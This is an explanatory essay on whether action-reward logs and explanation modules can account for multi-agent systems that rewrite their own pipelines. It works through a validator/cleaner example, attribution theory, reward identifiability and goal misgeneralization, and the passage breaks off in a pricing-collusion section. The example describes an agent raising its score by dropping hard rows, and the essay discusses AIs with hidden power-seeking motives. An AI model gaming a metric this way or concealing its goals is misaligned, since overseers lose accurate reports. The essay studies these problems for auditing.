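# Can logs of actions and rewards explain groups of agents that learn and change their own pipelines?

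## Agents that learn, pipelines they change, and what a log records

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses actions and pursues a goal. Many agents learn from experience. After acting, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that this number tends to go up. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. A policy can be a table with two entries or a language model with billions of parameters. Developers now assign several such agents to one job and let some of them edit their own prompts, memory, tools and code.

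When these systems change their behaviour, the people who run them want to know why. A common proposal is to record every action and the reward that followed it in an action-reward log, then use an explanation module to turn the log into an account that people can read. Versions of both ideas have been published. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, proposes keeping a verifiable history of the interactions in large networks of agents, then assigning responsibility with a graph of which agent influenced which. *Beyond Black Boxes* proposes building explanation methods into data pipelines that adapt themselves in real time.

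### Two agents and one score

A pipeline is the chain of steps, tools, prompts, memory and code that an agent's work passes through. Data preparation is the simplest example. *LLaPipe* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a data preparation pipeline as an ordered list of operators, each of which takes the previous operator's table and produces a new one. An agent builds the list one operator at a time, and its reward depends mainly on how well a prediction model performs on the finished table. The choice of operators can change that performance a good deal. On the avila dataset, a learning system picked a pipeline that gave 75.9% accuracy, while a long exhaustive search found one that gave 91.6%.

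Suppose a company trains a model every night to predict which customers will cancel a subscription. One in five rows of its customer table has no age. Two agents prepare the table. The validator goes first and keeps a list of validation rules, which are tests a row must pass to stay in the table. The cleaner then fills in missing ages in the remaining rows. It can use the median age or estimate each age from the customer's other columns. The model trains on most of the prepared rows and then makes predictions for rows the company held back. Both agents receive the same reward, which is the share of those predictions that are correct.

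The cleaner tracks the average reward for each of its two options. Once it has tried both, it picks the one with the higher average with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Occasionally picking the worse-looking option is normal in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), because otherwise one unlucky score could stop the agent from ever trying a good option again.

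Here are four nights of the log.

| Time | Agent | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 02:00 | Validator | Keep current rules | 0.82 |
| Mon 02:10 | Cleaner | Fill missing ages with the median | 0.82 |
| Tue 02:00 | Validator | Keep current rules | 0.85 |
| Tue 02:10 | Cleaner | Estimate missing ages from other columns | 0.85 |
| Wed 02:00 | Validator | Add rule: age must be present | 0.90 |
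| Wed 02:10 | Cleaner | Fill missing ages with the median | 0.90 |
| Thu 02:00 | Validator | Keep current rules | 0.90 |
| Thu 02:10 | Cleaner | Fill missing ages with the median | 0.90 |

In the cleaner's log lines, estimating ages scored 0.85, while the median scored 0.82 once and 0.90 twice, an average of about 0.87. So the median seems to work better, and the cleaner seems to have learned this.

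Filling gaps with the median is in fact the worse method. Suppose the company holds back 1,000 rows, 200 of them without an age. The model gets 720 of the 800 complete rows right whatever the cleaner does. Of the 200 incomplete rows, it gets 100 right when the cleaner uses the median and 130 right when the cleaner estimates the age. The totals are 820 and 850 out of 1,000, which match Monday's and Tuesday's scores. On Wednesday the validator's new rule removed every row without an age from both the training rows and the held-back rows. The model still got 720 of the remaining 800 right, which is 0.90. No gaps remained, so the cleaner's choice had no effect. The company still has customers whose age it does not know, but the score no longer includes them.

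The cleaner's policy still changed. After Tuesday, the averages were 0.82 for median filling and 0.85 for estimation. Wednesday's 0.90 raised the average for median filling to 0.86, slightly above estimation's, and the cleaner favoured median filling from then on. If an engineer removed the rule on Friday, it would take three more nights of median filling at 0.82 to bring its average back below 0.85.

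All the parts of this example already exist. *FlowPipe* (Ni, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems, HAIPipe and CtxPipe, that give each stage of data preparation its own learning agent and obtain a useful score only after the whole pipeline has run. Those agents choose from a fixed menu of operators, whereas *DataFlow* (2025), a framework for preparing data with language models, has an agent that writes and debugs missing operators. Another of its agents runs the assembled pipeline in a sandbox and changes its connections or parameters until the errors are gone. Databricks announced a commercial product, Genie ZeroOps, in mid-2026, at first as a preview. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a background agent that investigates pipeline failures, tests possible fixes on cloned data and applies a fix once a user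 approves it.

Even so, the example is somewhat more advanced than ordinary practice. In *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents*, Yan, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe that most agents in large companies keep the same model weights, prompts and tools after deployment until engineers change them by hand, and they argue that this should end.

### Why the cause is hard to trace

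**Each agent is part of the other's environment, and that environment keeps changing.** *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) sets out the usual mathematical description of several agents, in which the reward and the next situation depend on the joint action, the list of what every agent did at that step. Each line in the cleaner's log records only the cleaner's own action, so it doesn't explain why the cleaner scored 0.82 on Monday and 0.90 on Thursday for doing exactly the same thing.

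Let p be the share of nights on which the age rule is in force. Filling with the median is then worth 0.82 + 0.08p on average, and estimating is worth 0.85 + 0.05p. Estimating is therefore better by 0.03(1 − p), whatever the validator does, unless the rule is always in force, in which case the two are equal. The median has the higher average in the log because the cleaner happened to try estimating before the rule arrived and tried the median mostly afterwards.

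A patient reader can work this out for two agents and one rule. It is harder with many agents, both because there is more to read and because, as Kriuk (2026) points out in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, nobody can predict the behaviour of a group of adaptive agents in a shared environment from each agent's rules alone. Teams of language-model agents can also change membership during a run. In Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 system, for example, a coordinating agent has learned when to start further agents, up to 100 of them, according to the developer's figures cited by Zhang.

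**One shared reward mixes the contributions of several agents.** Between Tuesday and Wednesday both agents changed what they did, and the score rose by 0.05. If only the cleaner had changed, the score would have fallen to 0.82. If only the validator had changed, it would have risen to 0.90, the same as with both changes. The validator therefore accounts for the whole rise, which it achieved by deleting the difficult rows. The log can't show this, because it records the same 0.90 for both agents and contains no night on which the cleaner estimated ages under the new rule.

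Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it affects people who train agents as much as people who inspect them. *MarsRL* (2025) describes a team of three agents: a solver writes an answer, a verifier looks for mistakes, and a corrector writes the final version. Suppose the solver is right, the verifier wrongly reports an error, and the corrector still gives the right answer. The team earns a positive reward, which the verifier shares despite its mistake. *MarsRL* addresses this by scoring each agent separately against a reference answer.

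That remedy is harder to apply to data preparation because, as Ni and colleagues note, feedback comes late, from a downstream model, and no step has an explicit correct answer. They argue that using separate agents for separate stages makes the problem worse, since the stages depend on one another while each agent learns on its own. Zhang argues that if training spreads a single final reward evenly over all the decisions in a run, the signal about any one decision gets lost in noise as the run grows longer. This is an informal observation, without a proof, but it carries some weight given that Moonshot reports runs of up to 1,500 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.5.

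**A self-modification can change what later log entries mean.** A self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own pipeline, instructions, memory, code or training. Unlike an ordinary action, it lasts. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) draws the line where experience alters a component that the agent will use again, so merely storing a record does not count. Filling in ages on Monday is an ordinary action for the cleaner because Tuesday's run starts afresh, but the validator makes a self-modification when it adds a rule on Wednesday, since every later run begins from the new list.

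After that change, two columns of the log have different meanings. "Fill missing ages with the median" now names a step that does nothing. The reward is now accuracy on customers with complete records, so it can't be compared with Tuesday's number. Kriuk makes the general point that when a system reconfigures itself, the settings behind its outputs vary over time, and an operator can't tell which setting produced a given output without a record of how the settings changed.

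An agent can change many parts of itself. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the language model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold around the model, including prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An improvement step produces each new version from the earlier versions and some evidence, such as task results, records of past runs or written criticism. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides an agent into four parts instead: the model, the prompts and memory, the tools, and the workflow that connects them. An action-reward log does not record θ or Σ, and it holds only part of the evidence used to produce each new version.

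Sometimes agents also change the procedure they use to improve themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Self-Taught Optimizer, a program that receives its own code and a measure of quality, uses a language model to generate several improved versions, and keeps the one that scores highest. That version then carries out the next round of improvement. *SelfSearch* (2026) notes that when one agent both solves tasks and edits agents, a revision to its tools or instructions can also change how it makes later revisions. Two log entries that both read "revised own tools", one from March and one from June, may therefore refer to different procedures.

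The reward column can also be empty when a system edits itself. *SelfSearch* looks for better versions of an agent without using rewards. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) rebuilds the set of tools a model can use, also without rewards and without changing the model. An action-reward log of such a system would show scores drifting after an edit but no reward for the edit itself.

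### Interpretability, explanation and auditability

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes interpretability, explainability and auditability, which people often group together as "transparency". Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model's internal workings, and it mainly serves developers, researchers and auditors. Explainability is the capacity to give reasons for an output, after the fact, in terms that make sense to the people who rely on it. Auditability is whether someone can verify the records kept as evidence, reproduce them and trace them over time. Those records have to include provenance, meaning where a result came from.

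The cleaner shows that an agent can be easy to interpret but hard to audit. Its whole policy consists of two averages and a probability, so it is about as interpretable as a learning agent can be. An explanation module could report on Thursday that the cleaner chose the median because the median had the higher average reward. That explanation would be true, and a manager who read it would conclude that the median is the better way to fill in ages. An auditor would need more, such as the rules in force each night, the rows used to test the model, and some assurance that nobody had edited the log since. The eight-line log records only part of the rules and includes neither the test rows nor any assurance against editing.

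### Five levels of record

How much an investigator can work out depends on which records the system kept. Records can be sorted into five levels, each including everything in the levels before it.

| Level | The record contains | What the example would gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Actions and rewards | The eight lines above |
| 2 | Also observations and messages | On Wednesday the cleaner received a table with no missing ages |
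| 3 | Also action probabilities, policy snapshots and the update rule | The cleaner chose the median with probability 0.1 on Wednesday and 0.9 on Thursday, after the averages moved to 0.86 and 0.85 |
| 4 | Also pipeline versions and who changed them | The validator created a new version on Wednesday at 02:00, and its rule also removes held-back rows |
| 5 | Also model internals | If the validator is a language model, the activity inside it as it produced the rule |

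Real logs only partly fit this scheme. According to Yan and colleagues, existing agent logs typically hold prompts, outputs, tool calls, delays, errors and the amount of text processed. This is more than level 1 requires in some respects, but it doesn't include rewards. *LLaPipe* stores rewards and a numerical summary of the table at each step, which is some of what level 2 requires. But it saves a run only when the pipeline completes successfully, because the store is meant to guide later choices. Anyone investigating why a pipeline failed would need other records.

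Level 2 matters more as the agents talk more. Zhang proposes recording a run as a graph. Its points are events: a message, a tool call, the start of a new agent, a returned result, or a merger of several results. Its links show which events depended on which, and each event carries the name and role of the agent responsible. In the example, even one recorded observation would help, because a reader who saw that Wednesday's table had no missing ages would know that the 0.90 had nothing to do with how the cleaner fills them.

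Level 3 is the first level at which someone could recompute the learning. They could calculate the cleaner's switch to the median from the averages and the rule for updating them. They could also see that Wednesday's choice was one of the occasional tries of the worse-looking option, which the action alone doesn't show. *VST* (2026), a design for agents that search for investment signals, records some of this information. Its log stores each prompt, the tokens (pieces of text) that the model produced in reply, the logarithms of their probabilities, and an identifier for the state of the system. An investigator can use these to reconstruct a past run. Running the language models again would not reproduce it, because they draw their outputs at random. A full level 3 record also needs the update rule and the policy snapshots. When the policy is a large language model, each snapshot is a copy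 of all its parameters.

A level 3 log still doesn't show where the 0.90 came from. For that, the investigator needs level 4, which records the text of the new rule, the rows it applies to, and the name of the agent that added it. Yan and colleagues propose a similar format, in which each event includes the observation, the agent's internal state, the action, its outcome, the reward and further details. Each event must also be traceable to the exact versions of the model, the tools, the guardrails and the surrounding software. The system may add a reward that arrives late, as when a user complains the next day, but must leave the original record unchanged. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) argues that a log is evidence about an agent only if the pipeline records who wrote each line. Protecting those lines against later tampering takes further techniques, such as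 hash chains, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before.

Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's inner state to keep. In Yan and colleagues' format, "internal state" means text the agent produced, such as a plan, a scratchpad or a summary of its reasoning. It does not include level 5, the numerical activity inside the model. Yan and colleagues deliberately record only enough detail to assign credit and diagnose causes, and they doubt that a full dump of hidden reasoning would usually help an auditor. Raza and colleagues instead start from the principle that stakeholders should be able to observe anything inside an agent that can influence its later behaviour, within limits for privacy and security.

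The narrower position is enough for the cleaner, since the new rule completely explains its change of policy. The validator is harder to explain because the version history doesn't show why it added the rule. It may have done so because incomplete rows are often unreliable, or because dropping difficult rows raises the score, and the entry would be the same either way.

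## Theory: what a log can say about why a policy changed

To find out why a policy changed, an investigator can pick one record in the log and work out what the policy would have become without it. In the cleaner's log, the obvious choice is Wednesday's score of 0.90, which raised the average for median filling above the average for estimation. The investigator would then work out which method the cleaner would have favoured after Thursday's run if it had received that score but learned nothing from it.

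The answer depends on whether the investigator holds Thursday's choice fixed. If Thursday's line stays as it is (median filling, 0.90), median filling averages (0.82 + 0.90)/2 = 0.86. That is still above estimation's 0.85, so the cleaner favours the median anyway, and Wednesday's record seems to have made no difference. If the cleaner may choose again on Thursday, Wednesday's record raised the chance that it ends up favouring the median from 0.1 to 0.9. Had it learned nothing on Wednesday, it would have started Thursday favouring estimation and picked it with probability 0.9. With the age rule in force, estimation would also have scored 0.90, raising its average to 0.875.

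A replay recomputes the learning while keeping all later records fixed, whereas an intervention changes one thing and lets the system continue running. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) works out how far the two can differ and when logged data alone are enough to compute the result of an intervention.

### Two ways to remove a record

Rege describes learning as a series of rounds. In each round the learner meets a situation, acts and receives a reward, and an update rule turns the learner's current state into its next one. Every update has a weight, normally 1. A weight of 0 means the learner saw the record but did not learn from it. The influence of a record is the difference it makes to some measure of the final learner, such as the probability that it picks the better option. The same record can have different influences at different times because the learner's state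 changes, so Rege attributes influence to a particular occurrence of a record.

For a model that learns from a fixed dataset, replay and intervention agree on average, since deleting one photograph from a collection does not change the other photographs. They come apart when the learner's choices affect which data it collects next. Rege proves that the influence found by intervention is then a sum:

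influence = expected replay + correction for changed future data

Expected replay is the probability-weighted average of the results from replaying every future that could have followed the record. The correction multiplies the change in each future's probability by that future's final result, then adds up the products. It is zero if the record does not alter which futures are likely, or if all futures end the same way. The proof applies the product rule of calculus to the expected final result, which is a sum of probabilities times results. A small change in the weight of one record changes both factors.

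### An example with two arms

Rege illustrates the theory with a two-armed bandit, the textbook problem of a gambler choosing between two slot machines. The learner pulls arm 1 with probability p and arm 0 with probability 1 − p, and each pull pays 1 or 0. The learner works with the log-odds of p, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Write η for the learning rate, w for the weight of the record and R for the reward. The update is:

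- after arm 1: new logit = old logit + ηwR/p
- after arm 0: new logit = old logit − ηwR/(1 − p)

Dividing by the probability of the chosen arm makes the updates from rare choices larger, which compensates for their rarity.

Let η be 1 and let p start at 0.5. Arm 1 is better because it always gives a reward, while arm 0 gives a reward only half the time. The log records a reward from arm 0, then a reward from arm 1.

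The logit starts at 0, so p, the probability of choosing arm 1, is 0.5. The payout from arm 0 subtracts 1/0.5 = 2 from the logit, and p falls to 0.119. The payout from arm 1 then adds 1/0.119 = 8.39, which raises the logit to 6.39 and p to 0.998. If the first record is given a weight of 0, p is still 0.5 when arm 1 pays out, so the logit rises by only 2 and p ends at 0.881. Measured by replay, the payout from arm 0, the worse arm, raised the final probability of choosing the better arm from 0.881 to 0.998.

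This happens because the first record made arm 1 unlikely to be pulled, and the update rule gives unlikely arms a large boost when they are rewarded. The replay assumes that the learner pulled arm 1 next, which had only a 12% chance after the first record. An intervention lets the learner pull again, so it has to cover all three possible outcomes of the second round.

| Second round | Probability with the first record | Final p with it | Probability without it | Final p without it |
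|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 0.119 | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| Arm 0 pays | 0.440 | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.119 |
| Arm 0 pays nothing | 0.440 | 0.119 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Weighted average | | 0.190 | | 0.595 |

By intervention, the first record lowered the expected final probability of the better arm from about 0.60 to 0.19.

Rege states the decomposition for very small changes in weight, but it also works here for removing the record entirely. Replaying all three futures, weighted by their probabilities after the first record, gives an average effect of about −0.19. The changes in those probabilities contribute another −0.22, for a total of −0.41. Expected replay therefore gives the right sign in this example, but only about half the size of the effect. The misleading +0.12 came from replaying only the future that occurred, which is the only one a single log contains.

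Rege's theorem on sign reversal is stronger: even expected replay can give an influence with the wrong sign. In the proof, p starts at 0.25 and arm 1, which always pays, has just paid. A first-round learning rate of about 0.275 brings p to exactly 0.5. The second-round learning rate is above 1, and arm 0 pays almost every time. Influence here is the change in final p per unit of extra weight on the first record. With a second-round rate of 1.5 and an arm 0 that pays 95% of the time, the proof's formulas give an influence of −0.017 by expected replay and +0.225 by intervention. Extra weight pushes p above 0.5. In a fixed future where arm 1 pays, this makes the next increase in p smaller, and where arm 0 pays, it makes the next decrease larger, so p ends lower in both. Intervention also includes the effect of a higher p on which arm the learner pulls. The learner becomes more likely to pull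 arm 1, which raises final p on average, because p ends near 0.95 after a payout from arm 1 and near 0.05 after one from arm 0.

Rege's verbal explanation of this theorem does not match the proof. It describes a learner that pulls the worse arm, receives no reward, and therefore shifts towards the better arm. But the update rule multiplies by the reward R, so a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged, and the record of that pull has no influence by either measure. The algebra in the proof starts from a nonzero reward and is correct.

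### Why more replay does not close the gap

More replay cannot always make up for this. Rege considers the most that replay could provide, which is the probability of every future under the original learner and the result of replaying each of those futures at every possible weight. Even this information does not always determine the true influence.

The proof builds a family of environments that produce identical replays. The learner's state, θ, is a single number that is 0 after the first record, or −1 if the learner ignores that record. In the second round the learner receives a result of 0 or 1, which becomes its final state. The probability of a 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−γθ)), where γ describes how the environment reacts to the learner's state. When θ is 0, this probability is one half for every γ, and replaying a fixed result always returns that result, so nothing in the replays depends on γ.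 Yet if the learner had ignored the first record, the probability of a 1 would have been 12% with γ at 2 and 88% with γ at −2.

The case is artificial because the learner discards what it first learned as soon as the second result arrives, and the environment responds directly to a number inside the learner. The theorem therefore rules out a general method for recovering influence from replays, but it does not show how often real systems behave like this.

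### When logged data are enough

Logged data are enough in what Rege calls the action-only class, where the learner affects the future only through the actions it picks. The situations and rewards that follow may depend on the whole history so far, including the learner's earlier actions, but given that history, they must not depend on the learner's internal state.

In this class, an investigator can work out how likely any future would have been without the record. For each later step, the investigator divides the altered learner's probability of taking the logged action by the original learner's probability of taking it, then multiplies the original probability of the future by all these ratios. The probabilities of situations and rewards cancel, so the investigator doesn't need to know them to make this adjustment.

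In the bandit example, suppose many runs all begin with the same payout from arm 0. Runs that continue with arm 1 get a weight of 0.5/0.119 = 4.19, and runs that continue with arm 0 get 0.5/0.881 = 0.57. Replaying each run without the first record and taking the weighted average gives 0.595, the same value as the intervention gives.

The method has several conditions:

- The investigator knows the update rule, and can therefore compute the state the altered learner would have been in.
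- The investigator knows the probability of each action in each state.
- Every future that the altered learner could produce was also possible for the original one. Statisticians call this overlap.
- The investigator can compute the chosen measure of the final learner from the logged distribution of data.

The log has overlap because the cleaner occasionally tries the option with the lower average. If it always chose the option with the higher average, it would never have estimated ages on Thursday, and logging more Thursdays would not show what happens when it does.

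These conditions require level 3 of the five levels of record, which includes action probabilities, policy snapshots and the update rule. They also require two things that the log cannot provide. First, "suffice" here means that unlimited runs from the same starting history would settle the answer. A company usually has one history and has to fill in the missing runs with assumptions, for instance that each option keeps yielding the same reward as before. The validator broke that assumption on Wednesday, when the reward for median filling rose from 0.82 to 0.90. Second, somebody has to know from the system's design that the learner's internal state affects the world only through logged actions. Rege proves that if the state also affects later situations or rewards in some unknown way, two environments can generate identical logs and still differ in the influence of a record.

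### Small updates and short windows

Replay approximates intervention better when each update is small. For the bandit, Rege shows that the gap between expected replay and intervention has an upper bound proportional to the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the bound to a quarter. The result requires p to stay between some c and 1 − c, and the learning rate to be at most c/(1 − c). It doesn't apply to the example above, where the learning rate of 1 is too large.

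The guarantee also weakens as the run gets longer. With a constant rate η and n rounds still to come, the gap in the final p is at most n²η²/(16c³). With c = 0.1 and η = 0.001, this bound is 0.006 after ten more rounds and 0.625 after a hundred, which is too loose to be useful for a probability. The real gap may be far smaller, but a low learning rate alone does not make replay safe over months of operation.

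One compromise is to let later data respond to the change for a limited number of rounds and then freeze their probabilities, while the altered learner goes on learning. Rege gives an exact expression for what this leaves out. An omitted round matters only if the original disturbance is still present in the learner's state, the data depend on that state, and different data would change the final results. A short window is therefore reasonable for a learner that quickly forgets small disturbances, but a poor choice for an agent that makes a lasting edit to its own pipeline, because that disturbance stays until someone reverses the edit. Existing tools handle this choice differently. For example, *D'BEAST* (2026) replays a fixed log exactly after removing one update or only its penalty, while *RL-IF* (2026) estimates influence across several rounds of training.

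### Several agents

Rege's theorems cover a single learner. Extending their conditions to a group is an unproven inference, but the conditions are general enough to give some guidance.

The method can still work when agents interact. To the cleaner, the validator is part of the environment, and the action-only class allows the environment to react to anything in the logged history. Suppose the validator adds and drops rules according to what the cleaner did on earlier nights. Given those actions and scores, the validator's next move has the same probability whether or not the cleaner learned from Wednesday's record. The validator's probabilities therefore cancel, and the investigator needs only the cleaner's update rule and action probabilities. To learn what would have happened if both agents had ignored Wednesday's score, the investigator also needs the validator's update rule and action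 probabilities.

Rege proves that logged data can fail when an agent's internal state affects later situations through a channel missing from the log. For example, the cleaner might keep a note in shared memory about which method it currently trusts, which the validator reads before setting the rules. If the cleaner had learned something else, it would have left a different note, and the validator might have chosen different rules. Logging the notes would help. Logging the probability with which the cleaner wrote each note would help more, because the note could then be treated as another action in the calculation.

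If an agent can modify itself, the investigator may no longer know its update rule. When the cleaner can rewrite the code that turns scores into averages, the investigator needs every version of that code and the time each took effect. Even a complete record of these versions includes only the ones the agent actually wrote. Without Wednesday's score, the cleaner might have written a different version, and if that version appears in no logged run, the logs have no overlap with the counterfactual case. This problem is less serious when agents choose their edits from a short list than when a language model writes free-form code.

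People who investigate an incident often want to know whether that particular failure would have happened if one agent had acted differently and chance events had otherwise been the same. An intervention is less specific because it averages over fresh chance events. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) defines the effect of one agent's action within one recorded run, but data can determine this effect only under added assumptions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) assumes that the hidden sources of chance are independent of one another and, roughly, that a luckier draw never leads to a lower-ranked outcome. No log can confirm the assumption about luck, because no run shows the same draw under two different actions.

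### Long runs

Even where the conditions hold, reweighting becomes unstable as runs get longer, because a run's weight is a product of one factor per step. This is a known problem in off-policy evaluation, which uses one policy's records to estimate how well another would do. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) reports that, under some assumptions, the variance of such estimates grows at least exponentially with the number of steps.

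Reweighting can work for a record that barely changed the agent, but it fails for the records that changed the agent most, which are the ones an investigator cares about. Suppose the logged policy picks between two actions with equal probability and the altered policy picks them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. After 100 steps, an investigator needs roughly 50 logged runs to learn as much as from one fresh run of the altered policy. After 1,500 steps, the length that Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5, the investigator needs more than 10^25 logged runs. If the altered probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 instead, about two logged runs are enough even at 1,500 steps.

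*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) studies two popular refinements: reweighting each reward only by the choices that came before it, and reweighting by how often each policy reaches a given situation. Neither is certain to reduce the variance in runs of limited length, although under conditions given in the paper the variance grows polynomially instead of exponentially. The first is also little use for explaining why a policy changed, because the final policy depends on the whole run. Anyone who can restart the system can avoid these problems by running the altered version. Researchers do this when they make one agent in a simulated market deviate and watch how the others respond.

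### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

We can know which records changed a policy without knowing what the policy is for. Consider an agent that fills the gaps in a table and then submits it. Under one reward scheme, it earns 1 for submitting a filled table and nothing for anything else. Under another, it earns 0.5 for filling the gaps, loses 0.5 if it undoes that work, and earns 0.5 for submitting the filled table. If every run ends with a submission, each run earns the same total under both schemes. The best policy is therefore the same, and we can't tell which scheme trained an optimal agent by watching it.

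The second scheme is an example of reward shaping, in which developers add rewards along the way to speed up learning. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. This form adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward for each step. Φ can be any function that gives each situation a number, called its potential, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. In the table example, γ is 1, and Φ is 0.5 for a filled table that the agent has not yet submitted and 0 otherwise.

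*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the potentials in the middle of a run cancel when the rewards are added up, so over T steps the total changes by γ^T Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation). The agent's policy does not affect the first situation, and the other term goes to zero in an endless run if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward for moving between situations can change the best policy in some environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that single steps around a loop can carry positive shaping rewards, but the sum still reduces to the same two terms, so an agent gains nothing by going around the loop.

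The ambiguity also arises in groups of agents. Lu (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that this kind of shaping preserves a multiplayer game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no player gains by changing only its own policy.

Watching the agent learn does not resolve it either. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares two learners that estimate the value of each action in each situation. One receives shaping rewards, and the other instead starts with the potentials added to its estimates. Given the same experiences, both make the same updates. They also choose their next action with the same probabilities, as long as those probabilities depend only on differences between estimates. The cleaner's rule meets this condition, because it takes the option with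 the higher estimate nine times in ten. A log of its actions alone, however long, could therefore not show whether its developers had added shaping rewards or given it different starting values.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much different kinds of evidence leave undetermined about an agent's reward, assuming unlimited data. If an agent usually, but not always, picks the best action, its recorded runs leave three things undetermined: shaping, the reward for steps that the agent can never reach, and the way reward is divided among the possible outcomes of one action. For example, if an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, rewarding A with 1 and B with 0 produces the same behaviour as the reverse, because the average reward is the same.

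Often this ambiguity does no harm, because any reward function that fits well enough to give the same best policy also predicts the same best behaviour as long as the environment stays the same. If the environment changes, the predictions can differ. For example, if someone edits the pipeline so that the action always leads to A, the action is now worth 1 under one reward function and 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that for evidence with this ambiguity, the reward functions that fit can imply any values whatever for actions whose consequences have changed. An agent that edits its own pipeline makes this kind of change.

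### What logging the reward settles

An action-reward log avoids much of this guesswork because the investigator can read the reward instead of inferring it, but how much the investigator can learn depends on the log's detail. Skalse and colleagues show that even exact reward totals for whole runs leave some shaping undetermined, along with the reward for unreachable steps. In the table example, the total is 1 under either scheme. A log of the reward at every step would show the difference, provided it stores the number used in the update. If it stores only the reward from the environment and the training code adds shaping afterwards, Wiewiora's two learners again look the same. Because no reward log covers steps that never happened, the investigator needs the code that computes the reward for those steps.

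Even a perfect record of the reward shows only what training encouraged. The agent may have learned to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), this arises when a substitute goal leads to much the same behaviour as the intended one in training, but not in new environments.

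Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in small mazes. Each agent earned +1 for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for every other step. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. Even a complete and correct reward log from the red-cross stage would not show whether the agent had learned to seek red things or crosses. To find out, Brown and Young put 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, across 276 pairs.

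The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although training had not required any. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a simple ranking of objects correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. Shape mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second stage did not reward, so a log that began with the second stage would omit part of the explanation.

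Brown and Young could predict an agent's preferences fairly well using only the full sequence of objects rewarded during its training. They used one model with 57 parameters for all 298 agents in a larger set. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also worked for agents with two. But they had to fit the model to the results of tests in new mazes, so the training records could be used to predict preferences only after experiments on similar agents. All the agents shared one network design and one learning algorithm, and none had more than two stages of training.

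*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a related limit. The observer has records of an agent's decisions, circumstances and rewards, and can assume that the agent maximises the reward it expects and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it trained. The agent's behaviour in a new environment may still be impossible to predict. In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. The system could have either of two internal models, which fit every observation equally well. Then all patients start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. According to one model, treatment 1 now succeeds for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. According to the other, treatment 1 succeeds for 40% and treatment 0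 for 80%, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the system will choose.

Bellot and colleagues also derive limits on how wrong a prediction can be. These limits tend to be tighter when the new condition was already common in the logs, so logs are more informative about mild changes in circumstances than about drastic ones.

An Alignment Forum post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, similarly argues that AIs with different motives could behave identically in training and very differently once deployed. Its examples are an AI that wants reward, one that wants long-term power, and one with a patchwork of habits that happened to score well. The post doesn't test this with an experiment, but the argument fits the validator's case well. To find out whether the validator was removing unreliable rows or protecting its score, an investigator could give it rows that are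 complete and accurate but hard to predict, and check whether it writes a rule to remove them.

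## Simulations: tracing the cause of behaviour that emerges in groups

Researchers who simulate markets have better records than any investigator of a real company. They have every price, every profit and a copy of everything each pricing program has learned, and they can restart the market. Even so, economists have disagreed for years about why some very simple programs settle on high prices. Most of the progress has come from changing one thing in the market and rerunning it.

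### Two sellers that learn to price high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms selling similar products that cost them 1 per unit. In each period, each firm's program chooses a price from a list of 15 between 1.43 and 1.97. Customers buy one product, the other or neither, and lower prices attract more of them. If only one period mattered, the firms would settle at the competitive price of about 1.47, where neither gains by changing its own price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93.

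The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program remembers the two prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For every situation s and price a, it stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total profit it will earn from now on if it charges a. After each period it updates one estimate:

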